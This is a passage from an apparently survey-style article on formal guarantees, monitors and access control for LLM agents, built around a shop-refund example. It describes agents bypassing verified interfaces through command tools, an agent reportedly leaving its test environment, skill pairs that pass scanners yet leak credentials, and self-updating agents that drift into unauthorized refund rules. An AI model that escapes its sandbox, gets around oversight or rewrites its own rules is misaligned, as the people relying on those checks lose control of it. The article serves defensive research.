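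The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. M is a short abstract model that people can read, with policy Π_M. I is a detailed model of how the framework operates, with policy Π_I. Both accept the same actions. A relation R connects matching states of the two models, and a relation Q connects matching events. For example, Q might match "£60 paid" in M with "6,000 pence sent to the payment system" in I. The detailed model *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

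- The starting states of M and I match.
- Whenever two states match and I takes a step with action a, M can take a step with the same action, so that the events match and the new states match too.
- If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

The theorem has two assumptions, which people must prove for each framework. The first is that every step of M satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions. The second is that I refines M. The conclusion is that every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions. The argument goes as follows:

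1. Take any model and any run of I in which that model chooses the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. The starting states match, by the first condition.
3. When I takes its step with a₀, M has a matching step with a₀, and the new states match again. Repeating this for a₁, a₂ and the rest builds a run of M with exactly the same actions.
4. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so it covers this one. Every step in the run of M therefore satisfies Π_M.
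5. By the third condition, every matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

The argument does not depend on how the model chooses its actions, so it holds whether the model is helpful, acts at random or tries to steal.

Suppose the shop's model outputs a request for a £60 kettle refund twice. M adds the first payment to the order's running total and rejects the second request. If a programmer forgot to update the total in I, the states would stop matching after the first payment, and the second condition would fail. Dafny would reject the proof before the shop deployed anything.

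### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent moves through a graph of steps. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a set number of steps. In Dafny, a method with no body stands for the language model, so the checker must consider every action the method could return. One lemma proves that the starting states of the detailed and abstract models match, and another proves that each detailed step has a matching abstract step. A final lemma combines these with the safety of the abstract model to prove that whole runs are safe.

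Dafny then translates the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney ran the Python code on both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The language models that wrote the specifications and proofs processed 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens for each agent. That is modest for a formal proof but a lot for four kinds of action.

The policy makes only simple checks. The lemma's file rule requires each path to *start with* the name of the permitted folder. The path "/shop/../payroll/salaries" starts with "/shop", but on most computers ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to the payroll. Unless other code first converts the path to its actual location, this would count as a permitted read under the proof. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, so it would permit a £600 refund for a £60 kettle. The theorem could support the shop's refund rule,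 but someone would have to write that rule and prove it.

### What the proof still trusts

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in reality. For PocketFlow it consists of:

- the policy Π_I, which has to express what people want
- the relations R and Q, which have to match states and events in a meaningful way
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action and passes it to the framework
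- Dafny's proof checker and its translation into Python
- the assumption that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the checked interface

The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model, its training or its prompts, which is the method's main attraction. A fault in Python itself, the operating system or the hardware could also undo the guarantee, because the formal model doesn't cover them.

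The last item on the list is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool that runs arbitrary commands, and the password for the payment system is stored on the same machine. The agent could read the password and pay £5,000 directly, without any refund event occurring in the framework. The log would show a compliant run, and the theorem would still be true because it covers only the events in the model. Moon and Varshney warn that the guarantee collapses if an interface includes a general command tool, because the proof can show only that the agent used a permitted tool.

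They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from such bypasses, but sandboxes have bugs too. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026, had for nearly a decade let programs gain extra privileges.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the agent can't get around the interface, and a more capable model is better at finding a way to do so. OpenAI's agent left its test environment in July, and an agent that can do that could also get around the interface. The shop can make the assumption much more likely to hold by keeping the payment password on a separate machine that accepts only requests from the verified code.

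### How the methods compare

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Main cost | Does it cover plans made during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow check | No path skips a required step | The graph and its labels match the real workflow | Milliseconds, once a graph exists | Only if someone checks each new graph |
| Verified filter | The filter follows its contract | The contract and the filter's inputs are right | A proof for each policy, and in VeriGuard a model call to read the inputs | Yes, if every action passes through the filter |
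| Separating instructions from data | Limits on what untrusted text can influence or reveal | Labels are right, and all reads and calls are monitored | Tasks that the rules make impossible | Partly: Dongol needs a fixed plan, but Garby and colleagues cover newly written code |
| Framework proof | No sequence of actions produces a forbidden event | The policy is right, and no effect bypasses the interface | Proof work that grows with the number of action types | Yes, for all typed actions |

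The filter and the framework proof cover new plans because, like any monitor, they deal only with each action as it arrives. A workflow check can rule out a bad order of steps in advance, but only if people have already fixed the possible orders.

The shop could combine these approaches, using a graph for refunds, where the right procedure is well known, and letting the model choose freely among lookups that change nothing. Ordinary verified code could guard the payment system in both cases. Dantas and colleagues found no approach among their 38 studies that was at once sound (it never approves a violation), complete (it never rejects a run that follows the rules), scalable, faithful to what people mean and compatible with getting the work done.

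### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

Suppose the customer sends back her cracked kettle and asks for a replacement, but the agent misreads her message and refunds the £60. Staff had approved the refund, the warehouse has the returned kettle, the amount is correct and no attacker is involved. All four methods would accept this run, even though the customer doesn't get the replacement she asked for.

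The agent could also send her a permitted email that wrongly says the warranty has expired. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their guarantee because checking it requires understanding what a text means. Some researchers hope to prove things about an action's effects on the wider world, but none of these four methods is designed to do that.

A narrower set of actions leaves less room for such mistakes. The shop could require the customer to click "refund" or "replacement" before the agent can do either, and have the payment code check her choice. Her choice would then be on record, so a rule could refer to it. This works only for choices the shop has foreseen. A customer who wants half her money back and a new lid would still have to rely on the agent's judgement.

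## Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Suppose the shop splits its support work between two agents. The records agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the shop. The mail agent can email anyone but can't open a record. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, so each would pass a check on its own. But if the records agent passes what it reads to the mail agent, together they can send the address to anyone.

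### Why two safe agents can be unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about such cases. It represents capabilities as points, and a rule S → T adds the capabilities in T once every capability in S is present. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that an agent starting with A can eventually obtain. To compute it, one starts with A and repeatedly adds the results of every rule whose conditions all hold, until nothing new appears.

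For the shop, let r stand for reading records, e for sending outside email, d for having customer data, and f for leaking that data. The two rules are {r} → {d} and {d, e} → {f}.

| Start | After one round | After two rounds | Leak possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | {r, d} | {r, d} | No |
| {e} | {e} | {e} | No |
| {r, e} | {r, e, d} | {r, e, d, f} | Yes |

If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, a set A is safe when

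cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof of this theorem needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The rule requires both u₁ and u₂, so the closure of {u₁} is just {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is just {u₂}. Neither closure contains f, so both sets are safe. But the closure of their union, {u₁, u₂}, contains f, so the union is unsafe.

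This proof depends on the joint condition. If every rule had a single condition, anything the two agents reach together would trace back to one starting capability, and the agent holding that capability could have reached the same result alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. The rules are Horn clauses, statements of the form "if all of these, then that", which logicians had analysed by the 1970s. Petri nets, an older way of modelling processes that run side by side, behave the same way when nothing uses up the resources. Security researchers have also studied for decades how attackers combine small privileges into larger ones. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to agents and describe the boundary of the safe region. Since every subset of a safe set is safe, engineers can list the smallest unsafe combinations, such as {r, e}, and check any new team of agents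 against the list.

Spera also writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", which goes too far. The theorem shows that checking whether each part could cause the harm alone isn't enough, but a stricter test of the parts might be. If the shop rebuilt the mail agent so that it sent customer data only to the customer it was about, the rule {d, e} → {f} would no longer apply.

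Spera's model also misses some failures. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two between them. Both agents hold the same capability, so combining them adds nothing to the set and the closure looks safe. The model records whether a capability is present but doesn't count its uses, so it can't check a limit on total purchases.

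### How often agents combine capabilities

Spera looked for joint conditions in 900 task records from two public benchmarks and found at least one in 42.6% of the records. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where agents combine online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which breaks requests into tool steps.

TaskBench supplies its own labels for which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred them, and it counted a joint condition when a capability needed several earlier ones together and no single one was enough. Two people also labelled a tenth of the records by hand. Their agreement with each other on the ToolBench sample was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, but this doesn't show how often the program agreed with them. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results from them when the paper appeared in March.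 His company has a provisional patent on the method, so an independent count would be especially welcome.

Joint conditions are not always dangerous. Requiring both an order number and a confirmed return before a refund, for example, makes a shop safer. The 42.6% therefore measures how often tasks depend on several capabilities at once, but not how often the combination does harm.

### Harmless skills that do harm together

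Evidence of actual harm comes from agent *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anyone can download skills from public marketplaces, where scanners usually examine each skill separately.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, collected 4,000 public skills and chose 560 pairs that might together produce one of eight harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials or destroying files. Three security scanners each passed about 98% of the chosen skills. The team then ran the unmodified pairs in a sandbox and counted a trial as harmful only if the harm occurred there, which it did in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

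In one case, the first skill loaded a project's settings, including its access keys, and the second sent whatever data it received to an outside address. Each worked as described, but together they leaked the keys. The shop's records agent and mail agent would fail the same way.

These rates don't measure the risk an ordinary user takes by installing two skills, because the researchers searched for pairs with complementary abilities and used prompts that included information that helped the model connect them. In a separate test where the prompt described only a harmless task, the chosen pairs caused harm in 17.0% of trials and random pairs in 3.1%. The 3.1% rate is closest to the risk an unsuspecting user would face, though the researchers tested each random pair for only one harm. When they adapted both skills in a pair, the rate rose to 73.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the prompt that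 helped it connect the skills, and the scanners still passed 92% to 97% of the skills.

One remedy is to scan everything an agent has installed as a single package. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of a policy that flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. The policy passes a file-reading skill and a network skill when they are scanned separately, but flags them when they are scanned together. The combined scan is easy to run, but this policy would also flag most coding assistants. The shop would have to give up its confirmation emails, which require access to both the order record and outside email.

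A list of abilities can also miss harm that depends on how one skill uses another's output. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) therefore assesses the risk of each path between skills, and checks whether each handover keeps advice separate from authorisation. Suppose one of the shop's skills writes "a refund seems reasonable" and a payment skill treats this as approval. Nobody approved the refund, but the list of abilities hasn't changed, because the payment skill could already issue refunds.

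### Promises that fit together

Engineers have long used *assume-guarantee contracts*, the kind that the monitor ContrAgent enforces, to build large systems from parts. As Xiao and colleagues define it, a part M with an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G fulfils its contract if

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

A part fulfils its contract if the promise holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption fails, the part fulfils the contract whatever it does. A contract whose assumption can never be true is therefore worthless, because any part fulfils it. To rule this out, Xiao and colleagues check that some surroundings could satisfy the assumption. They also check that some part could fulfil the contract.

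The shop could give its two agents these contracts:

| Agent | Relies on | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | The database gives every record the right customer number | Everything it hands over after opening a record carries that customer's number |
| Mail agent | Any text with data from a record arrives with the customer's number attached | It sends numbered text only to the customer with that number, and sends nothing that carries two numbers |

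Suppose an email contains data from customer 17's record. The database gave the record the number 17, so the records agent attached 17 to the text. The mail agent's guarantee depends on the text having the right number. Since it does, the mail agent sends the text only to customer 17. No customer's record reaches an outsider, and the shop can still send confirmation emails.

The argument also holds only if nothing except the records agent can read the database and nothing can remove the numbers before they reach the mail agent. The shop should use ordinary code to attach and check the numbers, because a language model might leave one out by mistake or because a customer asks it to.

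In general, guarantees can be combined when each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees and known facts about the surroundings. The earlier courier case fails this test because the refund tool assumes the kettle is in the warehouse, while the courier's agent guarantees only a driver's scan. Comparing the two contracts would reveal the gap.

Two parts can also rely on each other. For safety properties, the reasoning can still work even though it looks circular. Suppose each agent keeps its rule at every step as long as the other has kept its own rule through the previous step. A first violation is then impossible, because both agents would have kept their rules through the step before it, so both would keep them at that step too.

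The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose the payment agent promises to pay the customer once the mail agent has notified her, and the mail agent promises to notify her once the payment has gone out. Both agents can keep their promises by doing nothing, and she never gets her £60. At least one of them has to promise to act without waiting for the other.

For now, the shop would have to make these arguments by hand. ContrAgent can express that one agent reads data another has written, but it treats other agents as part of the environment. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work.

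*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes that software modules for building tools come with guarantees. A company could then combine these guarantees to derive much of what it needs to assume. The paper also shows how such a derivation can mislead. For example, an agent's record may show a payment within budget even though the payment service added a fee. A proof could establish that the recorded amount stays below £60, but someone would still have to check that it matches the amount that left the account.

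### Limits on inherited authority

Agents often create sub-agents for parts of a task, and writing a new contract for each one would be impractical. A simpler rule is that a sub-agent never holds more authority than the agent that created it.

Wei and Xiong state this rule in terms of *grants*. A grant lists the effects an agent may cause, such as "send this summary to Alice", along with any conditions. One grant is at most as strong as another if it allows no additional effects and keeps all the conditions. They prove that if every handover follows this rule, and a checkpoint verifies each grant before an action takes effect, no agent in the chain can cause an effect that the original grant ruled out. The proof follows the chain one step at a time. If C₀ is the original set of effects and C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets passed down, then

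Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

so everything in Cₙ is also in C₀.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule separately to the purpose of the work, the kinds of data, the operations and the places where results may go. Each sub-agent must also have a smaller allowance for further delegation than its parent agent, so every chain ends. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract creates a sub-agent to format the summary. If the parent tries to let the sub-agent send results to an outside web address that the parent may not use, the system rejects the request before the sub-agent starts.

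Spera's result about subsets explains why this helps. Sub-agents that each hold part of their parent's authority together hold no more than the parent, so if the parent's set is safe in the sense of the closure, the team's combined set is too. But the rule can't make an unsafe parent safe. An agent that creates both the records agent and the mail agent must itself be allowed to read records and email anyone, so it could already leak the address. The shop has to narrow the parent's grant first, for instance to "email customers about their own orders".

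The subset rule also needs an extra condition for money. If a parent may refund £100 and gives each of two sub-agents a limit of £100, neither exceeds the parent's limit, but together they can pay out £200. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that

sum of the sub-agents' budgets ≤ what remains of the parent's budget

As with double refunds, the software has to check and update the remaining budget in a single operation.

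A more serious gap appears when the second agent has authority of its own. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an agent that lacks access to a sensitive tool and passes an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has it. For example, the shop's chat agent is not allowed to issue refunds, but it could ask the payment agent to "settle order 4821". The chat agent passes on no authority to pay, so the subset rule holds, but the refund is still issued because the payment agent uses its own credentials. To close this gap, the payment agent must act only on the authority that came with the request.

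Software can enforce the subset rule quickly. Wei and Xiong cite a system that tested the rule on 5,400 generated chains and took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a central service must sign every handover and rejects any that would widen authority. A model checker explored all 2,744,789 states of a limited-size model of this design and found no violation of the subset rule or five others. The check did not cover the code of a deployed system.

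Even correct permissions don't limit what someone can infer. For example, one sub-agent might be allowed to report the postcode of each late delivery, and another to report what the shop sent each day. Neither is allowed to name a customer, but someone who reads both reports might recognise a neighbour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the subset rule translates directly into formal terms, while limits on such inferences are the hardest of its seven requirements to formalise. Labels can show which sources contributed to a report, but they don't show what a reader could infer from it.

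### Thirty properties for a team of agents

Allegrini and colleagues model the system as a whole. Their first model centres on a *host agent*, which takes the user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, assigns these to other agents and tools, and combines the results. Their second model describes each sub-task from creation to success, failure or cancellation, including retries and fallbacks. They define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task life cycle, all in temporal logic.

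One of the safety properties says that the host agent calls an outside agent or tool only after a validation module has approved it:

AG(call(x) → validated(x))

Here AG means "at every point of every possible run". One of the liveness properties says that every request eventually gets a response:

AG(request → AF response)

where AF means "sooner or later, however the run continues".

The safety property would not prevent the leak described at the start of this section. A validation module that examines each agent separately would approve both the records agent and the mail agent, and the property would still hold while they leaked the address together. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the module works correctly, but that assumption would help here only if the module validated combinations of agents as well as single agents.

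Properties that each look reasonable can also conflict. In this framework, a sub-task may start only after all the sub-tasks it depends on have succeeded, and the host agent may respond only after every sub-task in its plan has started. Suppose the warehouse system breaks down and the return check ends in a permanent error. The refund sub-task depends on that check, so it never starts, and the host agent is never allowed to respond, which violates the liveness property. The shop would presumably want the host agent to apologise and explain the delay, but the agent can do that only if it is able to drop the refund from its plan.

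A model checker could find such a conflict before anyone built the system. So far, the thirty properties describe what a good system should do, and someone has to model a particular system to check whether it complies. Allegrini and colleagues hope to derive these models automatically from code, which would help substantially because companies change their agents often.

### Agents that meet as strangers

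In the example so far, one company could inspect all the parts and decide how they fit together. But if the kettle customer sends her own AI assistant to deal with the shop's agent, nobody has designed the two to work together, and neither side can read the other's code or instructions.

Several of the proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold here. Wei and Xiong's theorem about grants assumes a single original grant, but the customer authorised one agent and the shop authorised the other. A2A, a protocol through which agents find and instruct each other, lets an agent present a signed card with its claimed identity, but the card doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. Spera's closure requires a list of the rules by which capabilities combine, and nobody has such a list for an unknown assistant. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper that draws mostly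 on other fields, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that interacting agents can develop abilities that none of them has alone. If they are right, even a complete list of each agent's abilities would not be enough.

Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes them to another. Suppose the shop's rule is "refund £60 to the original card", but a partner's payment system has only a permission called "may refund". If the shop translates its rule into that permission, the partner's system will follow its own rules and still approve a refund to a different card. Wei and Xiong prove that a chain of checkpoints enforces every restriction if each translation preserves the restriction's meaning. The safest response is to refuse any translation that would lose a restriction, though some legitimate refunds would then fail.

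Many deployed systems don't meet the basic assumptions of these theorems. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 online servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a widely used protocol. About 41% exposed tools without checking who was calling. Wei and Xiong's guarantees also require an accurate list of the effects each outside service can have, which they acknowledge they can't ensure. They haven't yet measured their design in operation.

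The shop can still prove any property that its own software can enforce. To do so, it treats the customer's assistant as a source of arbitrary requests, just as it treats its own model.

The shop can't prove properties that depend on both sides on its own. For example, it can't prove that the assistant will keep a voucher code secret, that the assistant is asking for what the customer wants, or that the two agents will ever reach an agreement. To prove any of these, the shop would need a guarantee from the assistant and a reason to believe it, but at present it would usually have only the assistant's own claim.

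## Do guarantees hold when the agent learns and changes?

The shop can only test its agent, or prove something about it, as the agent is today. Tomorrow the courier may change its tracking codes, or the agent may drop its plan halfway through a case or save a note that affects every later case. Barke and Murali point out that ordinary program analysis usually assumes a fixed program, while an agent may revise its memory, plans and instructions as it runs.

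### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the shop | What the shop must check again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | The payment company starts reading amounts in pounds instead of pence | Facts on the monitor's record, and every assumption about outside systems | The logic of the rules |
| The agent's plan | The agent gives up on a replacement and tries a refund | Workflow checks, and any approval of the old plan | Monitors and framework proofs, which take each action as it comes |
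| The agent's persistent state | The agent stores a note about refunds | Test results, risk estimates learned from past runs, and scans of installed skills | Proofs about framework code that the agent can't edit |

*Persistent state* is whatever an agent keeps that shapes its later behaviour, such as memory, skills, instructions, settings or model weights.

A change in the systems around the agent can undermine even a framework proof. The proof matched "£60 paid" with "6,000 pence sent to the payment system". If the payment company starts reading amounts in pounds instead of pence, the same message pays out £6,000, although the theorem remains true of the old system.

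Changes to persistent state are harder to notice because the agent makes them itself, often after every case.

### How experience becomes persistent state

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey published in October, describe the agent as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ is the model's weights, M its memory, T its tools and skills, and W its workflows. Here t counts rounds of updating. Each round has five stages:

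1. **Run.** The agent handles a case and leaves a trace τ_t.
2. **Feedback.** Someone or something judges the result. At the shop, this could be the customer's satisfaction score, f_t.
3. **Proposed update.** The agent turns the trace and the feedback into a set of candidate changes, Δ_t.
4. **Selection.** A selection rule picks one candidate, δ_t*, or none. It uses an estimate of usefulness, û_t, and a condition c_t that says which updates are authorised.
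5. **Commitment.** The software applies the choice, which gives A_{t+1} = U(A_t, δ_t*).

Chen and colleagues keep û_t and c_t separate because an update may be useful but not permitted. One successful action may justify keeping a record of the case, but it doesn't authorise a general rule.

### From a true note to a bad rule

Suppose a customer's kettle catches fire and she can't post it back. A manager approves a £60 refund anyway, and the agent makes a note of it. Over the next month, the shop's memory software condenses old notes, and the agent writes a skill from the condensed version.

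| Form | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Note | "This customer was refunded without a return" | The fire and the manager's approval |
| Summary | "Damaged kettles can be refunded without a return" | The fact that it happened once |
| Skill | "For damaged goods, refund first" | Any sign that the policy requires a return |

An agent can learn a skill that breaks a shop's policy even when its notes are true and nobody has attacked it. Feedback makes this worse, because customers like refunds. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) illustrates the problem with a customer-service agent whose memory lists a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy, where success means a satisfied customer. If a customer then asks only what the exchange policy is, a refund is still the best answer by those figures.

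*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how such memories affect models and includes overgeneralising from a refund case among its 36 types of risk. Each model started with a mixture of sound and misleading memories and handled three related cases in a row, with each response added to memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. On 83 tasks with tools, the share of unsafe responses by DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. When the prompt included safety instructions, 89.1% of its responses were still unsafe in the third round with feedback. Because the misleading memories were present from the start, the growth of memory accounts for the rise between rounds but not for the high rate in the first.

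Storing a memory's authority along with its content helps. In AuthMem-Bench, a test described by Chen and colleagues, labels recording that authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs of cases, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. The shop's note could be labelled "exception for this order, approved by a manager", and the memory software would have to copy the label into any summary.

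### Safeguards around an update

The simplest safeguard is to keep the important rules where the agent can't change them. If the payment code requires a recorded return, the bad skill leads to broken promises but no wrongful payments. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent can't edit a skill while that skill is loaded in its session. Any attempt is logged and needs a person's decision, and an approved change must pass verification again before the next session.

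A second check can come before a memory takes effect. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a new belief, such as "order 841 qualifies for a refund", starts out as tentative. The software checks the evidence for it, its dates, any conflict with other beliefs and the status of whatever it came from. The agent can't issue the refund until the belief has passed these checks or the agent has dropped it. Li and colleagues searched 5,530,160 states of a small version of the protocol and found no violation of its main rules. However, even the strictest rule requires only that the memory contain at least one fully checked belief, which needn't be the one behind the refund. The tests with language models used a weaker rule. The note about the burnt kettle would probably pass the checks, since it is true and recent and contradicts nothing.

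Running every test again after every note would be slow. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, recheck only what an edit can affect. Developers declare which items depend on which, and for a set C of edited items the software checks

Closure(C) = C ∪ {v : some u in C leads to v through declared dependencies}

If the payment company changes its units, the closure of parts to recheck would include the payment call, the conversion of amounts and the worked examples in the refund skill, but not the note about late deliveries. In each of three small test settings with 17 constructed updates, rechecking only the closure cut the number of workflow runs from 32 to 8 and still rejected all 15 invalid updates. This works reliably only if the list of dependencies is complete. If nobody declared that the confirmation email also quotes the amount, the software wouldn't recheck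 the email.

Old facts also need to expire. An expiry date is enough for "the courier is on strike until Friday", but not for a memory the agent inferred from other information. For each inferred memory, *MemShift* (2026) therefore stores the versions of the sources and the definition it was based on. Suppose the agent has labelled a customer "regular" because she has placed five orders, and the shop then raises the threshold to ten. The software can detect that the label is out of date because the definition has changed, even though her orders haven't.

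### Undoing a bad update

If the shop deletes the note about the burnt kettle, the summary and the skill remain. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) records which items influenced which, and computes everything reachable from the bad item:

C(F) = Reach(F; E_inf)

F is the set of bad items, and E_inf is the set of recorded links of influence. The software first withdraws everything in C(F), then rebuilds what it can and puts back only the replacements that pass validation. The agent has to work without the refund skill during repairs, which is safer than letting it use the bad one.

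The EVOMAL experiment, which Chen and colleagues summarise, shows why derived items matter. Researchers planted eight malicious skills, which agents imitated when writing their own. After five rounds of updating, when the originals were gone, agents running on Qwen3 still reproduced the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, the pattern disappeared as soon as the originals did.

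Rollback fails if nobody recorded the links. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that a summary that blends many memories may destroy the links a repair would follow. Backups can also contain errors. When Yuan and colleagues had a model rewrite an agent's whole stored state at every step, one error persisted for eight steps and got into a checkpoint meant for recovery. MemTX can withdraw a false belief about a refund, but if the agent has already paid the refund, MemTX can only record the payment as a harm it couldn't reverse. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad update, or whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. Model weights are even harder to repair because they contain no separate note to delete, so the shop would have to restore an earlier version of the model and test it.

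### Two updates that look the same

All this assumes that somebody can recognise a bad update. Suppose the agent proposes one of two notes for handling damaged kettles. One says to look up the order, check that the kettle has been returned and pay the refund. The other says to look up the order, read the customer's past purchases and pay the refund. The shop tries each note on ten old cases in which the kettle had been returned. Both lead to ten correct refunds in the same number of steps, even though only the first would prevent a refund when the kettle hasn't been returned.

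Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, prove that a checker that sees only the scores can't separate such a pair. Let r(u) be everything the checker reads about update u, and g its decision rule. If r(u) = r(v), then

g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

because the same input to the same rule gives the same output. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since it would accept or reject both.

Duan and colleagues give an example from a simple game in which an agent must reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. With each of four updates, the agent earned the same reward of 50 in five steps. With two of them it left the sushi alone and scored 50 for safety, but with the other two it scored 0. They found pairs of updates with equal reward but different safety scores in four of the six game worlds they searched.

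DoppelVet looks for a twin of each proposed update before the agent stores it. It generates alternatives, for instance by changing one precondition in a note, keeps those that give the original checker exactly the same readings, and picks the one whose run looks most different from the proposal's. It then replays the proposal and its twin from the same saved state and asks a language model whether the proposal is riskier than the twin. The model judges the pair in both orders, and DoppelVet averages the scores. If it finds no suitable twin, it stores nothing.

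Duan and colleagues tested this with nine models as judges on two test sets. DoppelVet-Grid contains small programs for the game worlds, and DoppelVet-Tool contains notes for retail and airline agents. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Grid, update alone | Grid, DoppelVet | Tool, update alone | Tool, DoppelVet |
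|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | 0.780 | 0.922 | 0.599 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |

In the game worlds, the twin added little for the strongest judges. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only checkers that work from the scores, because these judges were given the full trace of each run. For a team that can afford a strong model, giving it full traces may provide much of the twin's benefit.

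In a longer test, 464 starting programs each went through ten rounds of self-updating. Under the original rule, 141 of them (30.39%) became less safe than their starting point at some stage. With DoppelVet, 2 did (0.43%), and neither was still less safe at the end. DoppelVet also kept 89.58% of the safe updates it was offered. The best competing method, in which four critics examine each update alone, left 6.68% of the programs less safe.

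The results for realistic agents are much weaker. When DoppelVet chose which notes a customer-service agent should keep, violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 new conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 24 cases where the choice of note affected whether the agent broke a rule, DoppelVet picked the safer note 16 times, compared with an average of 12 for random choice. The method also needs a system it can rewind, so the shop would have to run the replays on a copy of its database with a dummy payment tool. Because DoppelVet only compares notes with each other, it may accept a bad note if the alternative is worse.

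### A gate for rules the agent writes

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, published in September, let the agent write its own rules but not decide which ones it keeps. Their harness is software around an unchanged model, and it works in four stages:

1. **Detect.** An evaluator scores each turn and looks for a stall or a drop.
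2. **Notice.** The harness records the problem in a workspace that the agent can read.
3. **Heal.** The agent examines the failure and proposes a rule.
4. **Validate.** The harness replays up to three past failures and up to two "protected" cases with the new rule in force.

The agent keeps the rule only if the score the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the stored cases or the record of decisions.

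Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. It rejected 383 after a replay, and 211 of these (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have kept all 211. *SkillCycle* (2026) found the same pattern on a small scale. Only two of ten skill edits passed, and one of the rejected edits turned three failures into successes but six successes into failures.

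The agents' average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the gains were modest and only two were statistically clear. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and on τ²-bench's retail tasks Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps every proposed rule, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the gate. The harness raised the cost by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

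Rules that pass the gate individually can still do harm together, as skills can. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness started 0.017 ahead of the plain agent and ended 0.016 behind, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. A further check that replays stored cases under all the rules missed the decline, which consisted of small losses across many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues suspect that the rules conflicted or competed for the model's attention.

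The gate might also miss a bad rule such as "for damaged goods, refund first". It would reject this rule only if one of the two protected cases involved a customer who shouldn't get a refund yet, and the harness doesn't choose those cases for their relevance to the rule. Where replay was impossible, as on a set of command-line tasks, the gate monitored the next three sessions instead, and it rejected no rules on those tasks. A proposed rule is also in force during its trial, so the shop would still want the payment code to block wrongful refunds.

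### The danger of standing still

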